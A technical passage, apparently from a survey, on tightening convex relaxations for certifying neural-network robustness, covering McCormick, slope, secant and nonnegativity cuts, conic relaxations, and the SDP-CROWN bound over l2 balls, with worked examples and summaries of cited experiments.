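The semidefinite relaxation is loose because its matrix can be an average over several points. A cut helps if it rules out some of these averages. The notation ⟨pq⟩ means the matrix entry that stands for the product pq. Any quadratic inequality that holds for every true execution of the network becomes a linear cut on these entries, so the difficulty is choosing which inequalities to add. All the experiments below used boxes, mostly l∞ perturbations, so their results are not evidence about l2 adversaries. But the constructions carry over to an l2 ball with some changes.

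A small network helps to compare them. Let x range over the unit ball in n dimensions and give each coordinate two neurons,

aᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − ½) and bᵢ = ReLU(−xᵢ − ½).

The true maximum of Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ) is 0.5, attained at a point such as x = (1, 0, …, 0), because at most one of aᵢ and bᵢ is positive and their sum never exceeds xᵢ²/2. The maximum is n/2 under the triangle relaxation, and under the basic semidefinite relaxation it is 0.732 for n = 2 and 0.990 for n = 100.

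### Products of known bounds

Suppose p lies in [l_p, u_p] and q lies in [l_q, u_q]. Then p − l_p, u_p − p, q − l_q and u_q − q are all nonnegative. Multiplying one of the p terms by one of the q terms gives the four McCormick inequalities:

- ⟨pq⟩ ≥ l_q p + l_p q − l_p l_q
- ⟨pq⟩ ≥ u_q p + u_p q − u_p u_q
- ⟨pq⟩ ≤ u_q p + l_p q − l_p u_q
- ⟨pq⟩ ≤ l_q p + u_p q − u_p l_q

The two factors can also be the same variable, which gives the cut ⟨a²⟩ ≤ ua for an activation a between 0 and u. This cut corrects the bound in the one-neuron example from the previous section, where a = ReLU(x), x is within 1 of −0.8, and the semidefinite relaxation allowed an activation of 0.3125. Here u = 0.2, so a² ≤ ⟨a²⟩ ≤ 0.2a, and a is at most 0.2, the true maximum. In the n-dimensional network, the same cut lowers the bound from 0.732 to 0.667 for n = 2 but barely changes it for n = 100.

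A verifier can also multiply other linear inequalities, such as the upper lines of two triangles. The number of possible products grows with the square of the number of neurons, and including them can add a lot of computing time without certifying more images. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier semidefinite verifiers, one without such products and one with 10% of them. The comparison used two networks that classify digits, with l∞ radii of 0.026 and 0.015. Both verifiers certified 41 of 96 images on the first network and 56 of 100 on the second. The products raised the time per image from 559 to 3,699 seconds on one network and from 906 to 12,184 seconds on the other.

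For a ball, McCormick inequalities on the inputs remain valid but describe the surrounding box. At the centre of the unit ball they allow ⟨x₁x₂⟩ to be anywhere from −1 to 1, although x₁x₂ is never larger in size than ½. A better product multiplies the norm constraint itself by a nonnegative quantity. Since a ≥ 0 and ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ρ,

‖⟨ax⟩ − a x₀‖₂ ≤ ρa,

which is a second-order cone constraint on the matrix entries. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the ReLU constraint then gives

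⟨a²⟩ = wᵀ⟨ax⟩ + ba ≤ (wᵀx₀ + b + ρ‖w‖₂)a = ua.

One conic cut per neuron therefore implies ⟨a²⟩ ≤ ua, with u computed over the ball.

### Slope limits shared by two neurons

The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1. When the pre-activation changes from zᵢ to zⱼ, the activation therefore changes in the same direction and by no more, so

(aⱼ − aᵢ)² ≤ (aⱼ − aᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ).

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced this inequality for pairs of neurons that share an activation function. The two neurons can be in different layers, and Fazlyab and colleagues expect the coupling to help most in deep networks. A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 such pairs, so the user can leave some out to save time.

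Suppose two neurons are identical, so a₁ and a₂ both equal ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. Their true difference a₂ − a₁ is always 0, but the triangles and the semidefinite relaxation both allow ½. This value comes from averaging the inputs 1 and −1 with equal weight, using the correct values 1 and 0 for a₂ but 0 for a₁ at both inputs. The average satisfies every constraint of the basic relaxation. The slope cut excludes it because z₁ = z₂ makes the cut's right-hand side zero, which forces a₁ = a₂.

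When two neurons have similar weights, the cut limits the difference between their activations. If the ball is centred at the origin and the neurons have no bias, the cut gives a₂ − a₁ ≤ ρ‖w₂ − w₁‖₂. For unit-length weights 10° apart and ρ = 1, this limit is 0.1743, and the true maximum difference is 0.1736. Without the cut, the relaxation allows a difference of at least 0.5.

In the n-dimensional network the slope cuts add nothing. For the pair aᵢ and bᵢ, the cut reduces to

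⟨(aᵢ + bᵢ)²⟩ + aᵢ + bᵢ ≥ 0,

which always holds.

The slope cut does not involve the input set, so replacing a box with a ball changes only the description of the inputs. In the formulation of Fazlyab and colleagues, a box needs one multiplier per coordinate, while a ball or ellipsoid needs a single multiplier.

### Nonconvex cuts from secants

If the matrix came from a single point, every weighted sum s of the network's values would satisfy ⟨s²⟩ = s². Positive semidefiniteness guarantees only ⟨s²⟩ ≥ s². The missing half, ⟨s²⟩ ≤ s², is nonconvex, so a convex solver cannot use it directly. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, approximate it by secants, which are straight lines joining two points of the parabola. If s lies in [l, u], then

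⟨s²⟩ ≤ (l + u)s − lu.

Dividing the interval into pieces gives each piece its own secant, which lies closer to the parabola. A true execution falls in one of the pieces and satisfies that piece's secant.

In the one-neuron example, take s = x, which lies in [−1.8, 0.2]. The secant over the whole interval is the same as the lifted ball constraint, so the bound stays at 0.3125. Dividing the interval into halves and taking the larger of the two bounds gives 0.208. Dividing it into thirds gives exactly 0.2.

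Solving a separate semidefinite program for every combination of pieces would soon become too expensive. The sequential method instead looks for linear inequalities that hold in all the pieces:

1. Solve the semidefinite relaxation.
2. Subtract from each entry ⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩ the product vᵢvⱼ, and find the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the averaged points disagree most. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would leave no positive eigenvalues.)
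3. For each direction, solve two more semidefinite programs to find l and u, and divide the interval equally.
4. Solve a linear program that searches for an inequality satisfied in every piece and violated by the current solution. Add any that it finds, and return to step 1.

The bound never gets worse, and Ma and Sojoudi prove that it converges to the true value as the numbers of rounds and pieces grow without limit.

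The experiments used classifiers of iris flowers, a very small dataset, with l∞ radii of 0.15 for networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and 0.075 for networks with 15. The basic relaxation certified every flower on the 5-layer network and none on the deeper ones. Adding cuts with five division points per interval raised the certified share to 80% for 10 layers and 60% for 15. With 20 division points, the method certified 100% in a test with 15 layers. All these percentages are multiples of 20, so each network may have been tested on only five flowers. On the 10-layer network, each flower took between 143 and 166 seconds, more than half of it spent solving the linear program.

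Ma and Sojoudi also conclude that multiplying linear constraints together cannot tighten the relaxation. Their proof covers only the product of a − z with itself, which positive semidefiniteness already makes nonnegative. It does not cover products that involve upper bounds, and the cut ⟨a²⟩ ≤ 0.2a above is a counterexample to the general claim.

The method needs little change for an l2 ball. If s is a weighted sum of inputs only, with weights φ, its interval is φᵀx₀ ± ρ‖φ‖₂, which can be computed without a semidefinite program.

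### Requiring every product to be nonnegative

A ReLU neuron can also be written as two nonnegative numbers, a⁺ = a and a⁻ = a − z, at least one of which is zero. The product of any two such numbers, from the same neuron or different ones, is nonnegative. The doubly nonnegative relaxation therefore requires every entry of its matrix to be nonnegative, in addition to requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Brown and colleagues introduced it as a tractable substitute for their exact formulation.

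This condition closes the gap in the n-dimensional network. Positive semidefiniteness guarantees that ⟨(xᵢ − 2aᵢ + 2bᵢ)²⟩ ≥ 0. The ReLU constraints say that ⟨xᵢaᵢ⟩ = ⟨aᵢ²⟩ + aᵢ/2 and ⟨xᵢbᵢ⟩ = −⟨bᵢ²⟩ − bᵢ/2. Expanding the square and substituting gives

aᵢ + bᵢ ≤ ⟨xᵢ²⟩/2 − 4⟨aᵢbᵢ⟩.

The basic relaxation exceeds the true maximum because it allows ⟨aᵢbᵢ⟩ to be negative. Requiring ⟨aᵢbᵢ⟩ ≥ 0 and summing over the coordinates gives an upper bound of ½, which is exact for every n. This constraint is a McCormick inequality with both lower bounds equal to zero, so a verifier could add it for only these n products if it could identify them.

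The slope cuts are weaker. In terms of a⁺ and a⁻, the slope cut requires ⟨aᵢ⁺aⱼ⁻⟩ + ⟨aⱼ⁺aᵢ⁻⟩ ≥ 0. This restricts only the sum of the two products, although Brown and colleagues describe it as equivalent to making both nonnegative.

A test of the nonnegativity condition used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, over the box [−1, 0.1]². Without the condition, the relaxation had relative errors of 243 to 51,000, which makes the bounds useless. With it, the bound was often exact. The relaxation of Fazlyab and colleagues was sometimes exact on the same networks, but its median gap was orders of magnitude larger.

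*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) combines this relaxation with the low-rank factorisation from the previous section, using only two columns. On random networks of several widths and depths, all with the same input box, the doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The rank-two solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape.

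As with Chiu and Zhang's solver, the proof has to come from the multipliers. Because so many product constraints are active at once, the multipliers are no longer unique, and those the solver returns may fail to certify an optimal solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix. This search is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method has not yet removed the main computational burden of certifying a bound. Their timing comparison, which leaves out this search, used a toy network with a single allowed input. The direct solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, while the factorised version kept running. None of the tests used a trained network.

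The neurons' products are still nonnegative when the input set is a ball, and the calculation above used only that fact. Brown and colleagues' treatment of the inputs does not carry over. They turn each flat face of the input set into an equation with a nonnegative slack variable and constrain the products of those slacks. A ball has no flat faces, so its inputs contribute only the lifted distance constraint, unless the verifier adds product constraints such as ‖⟨ax⟩ − a x₀‖₂ ≤ ρa.

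### Cuts on the choice of wrong class

Boyer and colleagues combine the separate programs for each wrong class into one. An indicator tⱼ equals 1 if the attack targets class j and 0 otherwise, exactly one indicator equals 1, and the program minimises

f_correct − Σ tⱼfⱼ.

The minimum is the smallest of the separate margins. After relaxation, however, the program can spread the choice over several classes, so Boyer and colleagues add McCormick inequalities for the products tⱼfⱼ and three kinds of quadratic cut. One is ⟨tⱼtₖ⟩ = 0 for two different classes. Another is

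⟨tₖfₖ⟩ ≥ fⱼ − (1 − tₖ)Uⱼ,

where Uⱼ is an upper bound on fⱼ. When class k is the target, this says that its score is at least as high as that of class j. When it is not, the cut says only that fⱼ ≤ Uⱼ. For fixed scores fⱼ = 3 and fₖ = 1, with Uⱼ = 4, it limits tₖ to one third. The cut removes some feasible points, those where the target is not the highest-scoring wrong class, but never the worst case, so the minimum stays the same.

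The remaining cut adds two products of nonnegative terms:

(1 − tⱼ − tₖ)(fⱼ − Lⱼ) + tₖ(Uₖ − fₖ) ≥ 0,

where Lⱼ is a lower bound on fⱼ. None of these cuts refers to the shape of the input set. For a ball, the verifier would replace the input constraint and recompute the bounds on the scores.

Boyer and colleagues also remove neurons that are always on by replacing them with their linear formulas. They compared the resulting verifier with the earlier one that uses no products of linear constraints, on three fully connected networks trained against PGD attacks. Times are averages per image.

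| Network and l∞ radius | Combined program | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|
| 9x100, digits, 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| 9x200, digits, 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| FCNNA, 100 classes, 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image |

The combined program is clearly worth using for 100 classes. With ten classes, it was slower on both networks and certified fewer images on one of them. The improvement on 9x200 may not come from the new cuts, because the combined program also used 60% of the possible products of linear constraints. The main experiments vary the pruning and the number of classes but do not isolate the effect of the cuts.

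### Keeping only 2×2 conditions

The full matrix condition is the expensive part of all these methods. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, drop it. They start from the triangles and lift only a few selected products. For a selected pair p and q, let ξ, ζ and η stand for p², q² and pq. The method adds the four McCormick inequalities and

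p² ≤ ξ, q² ≤ ζ, η² ≤ ξζ.

The last condition requires the 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries ξ and ζ and off-diagonal entries η to be positive semidefinite. This is equivalent to the second-order cone constraint ‖(2η, ξ − ζ)‖₂ ≤ ξ + ζ. The ReLU identity a² = az links the products to the network. Selected terms of this identity appear explicitly, and a residual r, confined to an interval, represents the rest.

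In the n-dimensional network, these small conditions imply Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ 1. For the pair xᵢ and aᵢ, the ReLU identity gives η = ζ + aᵢ/2, so (ζ + aᵢ/2)² ≤ ξζ. The left-hand side is at least 2ζaᵢ, so aᵢ ≤ ξ/2. The same holds for bᵢ, and summing over all coordinates gives the bound.

| Constraints | n = 2 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 1 | 50 |
| Triangles and 2×2 conditions on every pair (xᵢ, aᵢ) and (xᵢ, bᵢ) | 1 | 1 |
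| Semidefinite | 0.732 | 0.990 |
| Semidefinite and slope cuts | 0.732 | 0.990 |
| Semidefinite and ⟨a²⟩ ≤ ua | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| Semidefinite and nonnegative products | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding ⟨aᵢbᵢ⟩ ≥ 0 to the 2×2 conditions would not help, because the proof that used it squares a combination of three quantities.

### Why the conic bound lies between the other two

Suppose all the relaxations use the same interval for every variable. The conic relaxation contains every constraint of the linear program, so its minimum margin is at least as high. Now take a full positive semidefinite matrix that also satisfies the conic relaxation's linear constraints. Each of its 2×2 blocks is positive semidefinite, so the matrix satisfies all the conic conditions too. Hence

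linear bound ≤ conic bound ≤ semidefinite bound ≤ true minimum.

The semidefinite bound can be strictly tighter because the 2×2 conditions do not rule out every inconsistency among three quantities. If ⟨p²⟩ = ⟨q²⟩ = ⟨s²⟩ = 1 and all three cross products equal −1, every 2×2 condition holds. But ⟨(p + q + s)²⟩ would be −3, which violates the full semidefinite condition.

The ordering also depends on the semidefinite program keeping the triangles. Without them it can reverse, as in the one-neuron example.

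### How the method selects pairs

For each image and wrong class, a backward pass in the style of CROWN gives every neuron j a coefficient γⱼ, which estimates its influence on the margin. The method ranks unstable neurons by |γⱼ| times the width of their interval, and ranks values from the preceding layer by interval width alone. It then scores pairs of the top candidates:

- An input or earlier activation i with a neuron j scores |γⱼ| |Wⱼᵢ| times the width of i's interval times the upper bound on aⱼ.
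- Two neurons in the same layer score |γⱼγₖ| times the product of their upper bounds.
- Two values from the preceding layer score the product of their widths, each weighted by its total influence on the top neurons.

By default, the method keeps 16, 8 and 8 pairs of these kinds per hidden layer. Adding pairs never loosens the bound if the intervals stay fixed. However, the scores measure size, not whether two neurons conflict. In the n-dimensional network with n = 100, all 19,900 pairs of neurons have the same score, although only 100 of them matter to the doubly nonnegative bound. The 16 products of inputs with activations would cover 16 of the 200 neurons, leaving the bound at 46 or more.

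For an l2 ball, the lifted ball constraint replaces the separate limits on each ξᵢ, and the residual needs a new interval. Maleki and colleagues bound each omitted product separately, so their interval's width depends on the l1 norm of the omitted weights. Over a ball, the omitted weights w′ contribute at most (w′ᵀx₀ + ρ‖w′‖₂)a. With 784 equal weights, the l1 norm is 28 times the l2 norm, so keeping the box formula would make the interval much wider than necessary.

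### Results on boxes, and the CORE cascade

Maleki and colleagues ran their main comparison at an l∞ radius of 0.1 on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The classifier was trained using a semidefinite bound, which probably favours semidefinite verifiers.

| Verifier | Verified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | not reported |
| Conic | 52.31% | 0.31 |
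| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| CORE | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| CORE with a faster semidefinite stage | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| PGD upper bound | 90.00% | – |

The conic method closes over half of the gap between the linear and semidefinite verifiers with about a thousandth of the semidefinite verifier's computation. On a small convolutional digit classifier at radius 0.01, it verified 86.67% of images, while the linear verifier verified none. On a similar classifier for colour photographs at radius 0.001, it verified 41.02% and the linear verifier 2.00%. The linear verifier follows Wong and Kolter's fast method and runs in different software, so some of these gains may come from the implementation rather than the conic cuts.

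The comparison with α,β-CROWN is much closer. It covered 18 combinations of network and radius, with radii of 0.1 to 0.3 for digits and 1/255 or 2/255 for photographs. The conic method verified more images in 14 combinations, the same number in three and fewer in one, with a largest lead of 2.67 percentage points. It was slower, taking 43 seconds per digit to α,β-CROWN's 40, and about 305 seconds per photograph to α,β-CROWN's 120. In two further tests, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory, while the conic method verified 8.00% and 7.33% of images, far below the PGD upper bounds of 32.00% and 34.33%.

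CORE is a cascade that runs the slow semidefinite verifier only on the wrong classes that need it. For each wrong class, it tries the linear bound, then the conic bound, then the semidefinite one, and moves to the next class as soon as a bound succeeds. If the semidefinite bound fails for any class, CORE stops and leaves the image uncertified. It therefore certifies every image that the semidefinite verifier would. The cascade works for any norm, provided that every stage is valid for that norm's ball, but the time saved depends on how often the faster stages succeed.

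### When extra cuts add nothing

Cuts cannot tighten a relaxation that is already exact, as it is for a single neuron whose pre-activation at the centre is at least 0. For a box, Azuma and colleagues extend this result to layers in which each neuron has its own single input, since the problem then splits into single neurons. Their proofs omit the slope cuts, and they note that adding these cuts keeps the relaxation exact.

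They draw the same conclusion for any single layer over a ball, but they rely on a theorem that the previous section's counterexample contradicts. The example with two copies of ReLU(x) also contradicts the conclusion about slope cuts. Its input set is a one-dimensional ball and both pre-activations are 0 at the centre, yet the slope cut lowers the largest allowed difference from ½ to its true value, 0.

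The basic relaxation is already exact over a ball for some networks, such as the unit-ball example and the two-neuron network from the first section, so none of these cuts could improve either bound. A rank-one solution to the basic relaxation shows that it is exact, so a verifier that finds one can stop without adding cuts.

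## How can the ball constraint be built into bound propagation?

The semidefinite and conic cuts tighten relaxations that are already slow to solve. SDP-CROWN, by Chiu and colleagues, takes only the ball constraint from those relaxations and adds it to α-CROWN. It keeps α-CROWN's slopes and changes only its offsets, which were the source of all the error in the unit-ball example.

### The bound for one layer

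Suppose the pre-activations z of a layer lie in a ball with centre z₀ and radius ρ. When each neuron simply reads one input, this is the input ball itself. Let c hold the weights that the backward pass has put on the layer's activations, and let g be any slope. The main theorem of the *SDP-CROWN* paper is that, for every λ > 0 and every z in the ball,

cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz + h(g, λ),

where

h(g, λ) = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖z₀‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ]

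and φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λz₀ᵢ, gᵢ + λz₀ᵢ, 0}.

The right-hand side of the inequality is linear in z, so bound propagation can use it like any other linear bound. The inequality adds only one unknown per layer, λ, whereas a semidefinite relaxation has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. Computing h takes a few operations per neuron.

### An elementary derivation

For a given slope g, the best offset is the minimum of cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz over the ball. This minimization is nonconvex, and the ball constraint couples all the coordinates. A Lagrange multiplier separates them, as it did for the constraint ‖a‖₂ ≤ 1 in the section on nonlinear cuts.

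1. Give the constraint ‖z − z₀‖₂² ≤ ρ² the weight λ/2. Inside the ball, (λ/2)(‖z − z₀‖₂² − ρ²) is at most 0, so adding it to the objective can only lower the objective.
2. Minimise the new expression over all z, inside the ball or not. This can only lower the result further. The expression is now a constant, −λρ²/2, plus a separate term for each coordinate:

   cᵢReLU(zᵢ) − gᵢzᵢ + (λ/2)(zᵢ − z₀ᵢ)².

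3. For zᵢ ≥ 0, the ReLU equals zᵢ, and the term is

   (λ/2)zᵢ² + (cᵢ − gᵢ − λz₀ᵢ)zᵢ + (λ/2)z₀ᵢ².

If the middle coefficient is negative, the minimum is −(cᵢ − gᵢ − λz₀ᵢ)²/(2λ) + (λ/2)z₀ᵢ². Otherwise the minimum is (λ/2)z₀ᵢ², at zᵢ = 0.
4. For zᵢ ≤ 0, the ReLU is 0. Substituting v = −zᵢ gives the same quadratic in v, except that the middle coefficient is gᵢ + λz₀ᵢ.
5. The lower of the two minima is −φᵢ²/(2λ) + (λ/2)z₀ᵢ². Summing this over the coordinates and adding the constant gives h(g, λ).

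Steps 1 and 2 hold for any positive λ, so the verifier can stop tuning λ at any time and still have a valid bound. A very small λ barely penalises leaving the ball, so the minimising z in step 2 lies far outside it. A very large λ keeps z near the centre but makes the constant −λρ²/2 very negative. If the minimising z lies on the surface of the ball, the added term is zero there and the offset is the best possible for that slope.

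For a fixed slope, h is concave in λ because it is a minimum of functions linear in λ, so a search over λ alone cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. Chiu and colleagues tune α and λ together with 300 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method. They start with learning rates of 0.5 for α and 0.05 for λ, and shrink both by 2% per step.

### The same formula from a semidefinite program

Chiu and colleagues reach the formula by another route, which explains the method's name. They split each neuron into the same nonnegative parts, a⁺ and a⁻, as the doubly nonnegative relaxation, so that z = a⁺ − a⁻ and a⁺a⁻ = 0. Let P and Q stand for the squares of the two parts. The ball constraint becomes linear:

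Σ(Pᵢ + Qᵢ) − 2z₀ᵀ(a⁺ − a⁻) + ‖z₀‖₂² ≤ ρ².

Each neuron also gets a 3-by-3 matrix of the products of 1, a⁺ and a⁻, which must be positive semidefinite. Its entry for a⁺a⁻ is zero. A known theorem on sparse matrices then lets them split the 3-by-3 condition into two smaller ones:

(a⁺)² ≤ δP and (a⁻)² ≤ (1 − δ)Q, for some δ between 0 and 1.

This δ behaves like the relaxed on/off indicator. If the matrix is an average over several points, δ can be the fraction of those points at which the neuron is on.

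The last step is to take the dual, which means giving every constraint a multiplier. With μᵢ as the multiplier that links the two conditions for neuron i, the dual problem is to maximise

−½[λ(ρ² − ‖z₀‖₂²) + Σμᵢ]

subject to

λμᵢ ≥ (cᵢ − gᵢ − λz₀ᵢ − sᵢ)² and λμᵢ ≥ (gᵢ + λz₀ᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where sᵢ and tᵢ are nonnegative multipliers for a⁺ ≥ 0 and a⁻ ≥ 0. The best sᵢ and tᵢ cancel whatever is positive inside the brackets. What remains is μᵢ ≥ φᵢ²/λ, and choosing the smallest allowed μᵢ gives h(g, λ) again. (The paper's appendix prints cᵢ in place of gᵢ in some intermediate versions of the second condition, but the final dual is correct.)

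Any values that satisfy the dual's constraints give a lower bound, as in the elementary derivation. Only λ is left to choose, so no semidefinite solver is needed.

### When the centre is zero

With z₀ = 0, φ = min{c − g, g, 0} no longer depends on λ, and the offset is

−½(λρ² + ‖φ‖₂²/λ).

The two terms in the brackets have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at λ = ‖φ‖₂/ρ, and the best offset is

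−ρ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖₂.

No larger offset is valid for the same slope. The term cᵢReLU(zᵢ) − gᵢzᵢ equals (cᵢ − gᵢ)|zᵢ| when zᵢ is positive and gᵢ|zᵢ| when it is negative. Both are at least φᵢ|zᵢ|, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the sum over i is at least −ρ‖φ‖₂. The sum equals this bound when |zᵢ| = ρ|φᵢ|/‖φ‖₂ and each zᵢ has the sign that gives the smaller of cᵢ − gᵢ and gᵢ.

α-CROWN's slopes simplify the formula further. Around a zero centre, a neuron with a negative weight has the slope gᵢ = cᵢ/2, so cᵢ − gᵢ and gᵢ are equal. A neuron with a positive weight has φᵢ = 0. The new offset is therefore −ρ times the l2 norm of the negative part of g, in place of the l1 norm in the box-based offset. It is never looser in this case, and tighter by a factor of at most √n. One passage in the paper describes the gain as at least √n, but the theorem proves "at most".

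In the unit-ball example with the objective −Σ ReLU(xᵢ), every entry of g and φ is −½, so the formula gives an offset of −√n/2, which makes the bound exactly −√n. For n = 2, the case Chiu and colleagues draw in their conference slides, the offset rises from −1 to −0.707.

For n = 100, the best multiplier is λ = 5, but the choice does not have to be precise:

| λ | Offset | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −25.25 | −30.25 |
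| 1 | −13 | −18 |
| 5 | −5 | −10 |
| 20 | −10.63 | −15.63 |
| Box-based offset | −50 | −55 |

If the margin is 20 − Σ ReLU(xᵢ), any λ between about 0.86 and 29.1 is good enough to certify the network.

For the objective −Σ|xᵢ|, the bound improves by the full factor of √n. The neurons come in pairs with pre-activations xᵢ and −xᵢ, so the vector of all 2n pre-activations is √2 times as long as x and lies in a ball of radius √2. Every entry of φ is −½, so its length is √(2n)/2 and the offset is −√n. The slopes within each pair cancel, so nothing else is subtracted. For n = 100, the bound is −10, which is exact, while the box gives −100.

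### The new offset in the backward pass

In a deeper network, the verifier needs a ball for the pre-activations of every hidden layer, with its own centre z₀⁽ᵏ⁾ and radius ρ⁽ᵏ⁾. The simplest way to get the radius is to multiply the previous one by the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The backward pass then runs as in α-CROWN, except that at each hidden layer SDP-CROWN adds h(g⁽ᵏ⁾, λ⁽ᵏ⁾), computed from the layer's ball, to the running offset instead of the constants of the upper lines. The weights c⁽ᵏ⁾ on the layer's activations and the slope g⁽ᵏ⁾ are the same as in α-CROWN, so an unstable neuron gets the slope αᵢcᵢ if its weight is positive and cᵢuᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) if it is negative.

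The pre-activations of layer k stay in the layer's ball for every allowed input, so each replacement is valid and the final bound is too. With the same intervals and α, the slopes are identical to α-CROWN's, so the two final bounds differ by the sum of the differences between their offsets.

Chiu and colleagues work through the earlier example of a network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| over the unit ball around (1, 1). Loose intervals gave a lower bound of −2, while the true minimum is −√2. The first layer swaps the two inputs. The second layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ from the first layer's activations, and the output is minus the sum of the two resulting activations.

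With the loose interval [−2, 2] for each second-layer pre-activation, both slopes are −½ and the box-based offset is −2. The weight matrix stretches vectors by at most a factor of 2, so the pre-activations lie in a ball of radius 2 around the origin. Here φ = (−½, −½), and the ball-based offset is −2 × 0.707 ≈ −√2, reached at λ ≈ 0.354.

The two slopes cancel in the backward pass, so the first layer has c = 0 and g = 0. Its ball has centre (1, 1) and radius 1, and the formula gives an offset of −λ/2. The best offset is 0, reached as λ goes to 0. The final bound is −√2, which is the true minimum, even though the verifier started from the loose intervals.

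### When the centre is not zero

Chiu and colleagues prove exactness and the √n comparison only for a single layer with a ball centred at the origin. For other centres and deeper networks, they rely on experiments. The 100-neuron example shows how much can change when the ball moves. The objective is again to minimise −Σ ReLU(xᵢ), with radius 2 and every coordinate of the centre equal to m.

| m | True minimum | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
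|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −120 | −165 | −120 |
| 0 | −20 | −110 | −20 |
| −1 | −1 | −55 | −10 |

The bound is still exact at m = 1. At m = −1, it is much tighter than α-CROWN's but ten times the true minimum.

With few neurons, the offset from the ball formula can be worse than the box-based one. Take a single neuron with z within 1 of −0.8 and the objective −ReLU(z), whose true minimum is −0.2. The upper line has slope 0.1, so g = −0.1. The box-based offset is −0.18, which makes α-CROWN exact. The best offset from the ball formula is −0.34, at λ = 0.5, which lowers the bound to −0.36.

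The cause is the same as for the semidefinite relaxation of this neuron, where the ball constraint holds only on average. The elementary derivation also shows this, because the expression in step 2 has two minimisers at λ = 0.5, z = 1 and z = −1. The point z = 1 is well outside the ball, 1.8 from its centre, while z = −1 is only 0.2 from the centre, and no λ puts a minimiser on the ball's surface.

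The two-neuron network from the first section, whose pre-activations fill a disc of radius 5 around (3, 4), has the same problem. With the best α, the box-based offset is −0.9 and α-CROWN proves a margin of 0.1. The ball formula gives an offset of −1.25, so the bound drops to −0.25 and the verifier can no longer certify the network.

Both offsets are valid for the same slope, so a verifier can compute both at each layer and keep the larger. It can also combine them in one formula.

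### Adding the intervals back

An appendix to the *SDP-CROWN* paper derives a bound that has to hold only where the ball and the box overlap. The ball can exclude all 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional box, and the box can exclude the parts of the ball that no input reaches.

The derivation needs one more multiplier per neuron. On the interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line of the triangle says that

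(u − l)ReLU(z) − uz − u|l| ≤ 0.

The left-hand side equals |l||z| − u|l| on the positive side and u|z| − u|l| on the negative side. Giving this constraint a multiplier τᵢ ≥ 0 and repeating the steps above leads to

h(g, λ, τ) = −Σ τᵢuᵢ|lᵢ| − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖z₀‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ],

with

φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ + τᵢ|lᵢ| − λz₀ᵢ, gᵢ + τᵢuᵢ + λz₀ᵢ, 0}.

Setting every τᵢ to 0 gives the ball formula, and letting λ go to 0 with suitable τᵢ gives α-CROWN. For an unstable neuron with a negative weight, setting τᵢ = |cᵢ|/(uᵢ − lᵢ) cancels everything in φᵢ except the terms with λ. Letting λ go to 0 then leaves −|cᵢ|uᵢ|lᵢ|/(uᵢ − lᵢ), the constant of the upper line. The best combined offset is therefore at least as good as that of the ball formula or α-CROWN. In the one-neuron example, τ = 0.5 restores −0.18.

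The combined formula can also do better than the larger of the two offsets, because each neuron has its own τᵢ. The verifier can use the interval for a neuron that is nearly always off and rely on the ball for the rest of the layer. A neuron that is always off can use the interval [l, 0], and its multiplier doesn't loosen the bound because u = 0.

The extension adds n more parameters, so the method no longer adds only one per layer. These parameters are as easy to tune as α, and any nonnegative values keep the bound valid. The same appendix also replaces the ball with an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which amounts to dividing each coordinate by the ellipsoid's half-length in that direction before applying the ball formula.

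### The inherited slope

Even the combined formula gives only 0.1 on the small two-neuron network, the same as α-CROWN, while the true minimum margin is 0.2. One reason for the gap is that α sets only the slope of a ReLU's lower line, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so it cannot change the slope of a neuron with a negative weight.

That fixed slope is the right one for a box. For a single neuron, the upper line touches the ReLU's graph at both ends of the interval, so any lower line would be invalid. Over a ball in many dimensions, a different slope may allow a much better offset. The row with m = −1 in the table above shows how keeping the fixed slope loosens the bound. The inherited slope is −0.25 for every neuron, and SDP-CROWN finds the best possible offset for it, −30, so the bound of −10 is the best that this slope allows.

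The theorem itself accepts any slope. With g = 0 and λ = ½, it gives the exact value of −1 in that example. In the small two-neuron network, g = 0 and λ = ¼ give φ = (0, −2) and an offset of −8, so the margin is at least 0.2, which is also exact. A slope of zero is generally a poor choice, because it passes nothing back to earlier layers, so the bound loses what they could contribute.

Chiu and colleagues noted in 2025 that a verifier could optimise g directly, but they kept α-CROWN's slopes. In their 2026 work on affine images, they call the inherited slope the original method's central weakness and let the verifier choose the slope freely.

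## What happens to the ball in deeper layers, and how can its shape be kept?

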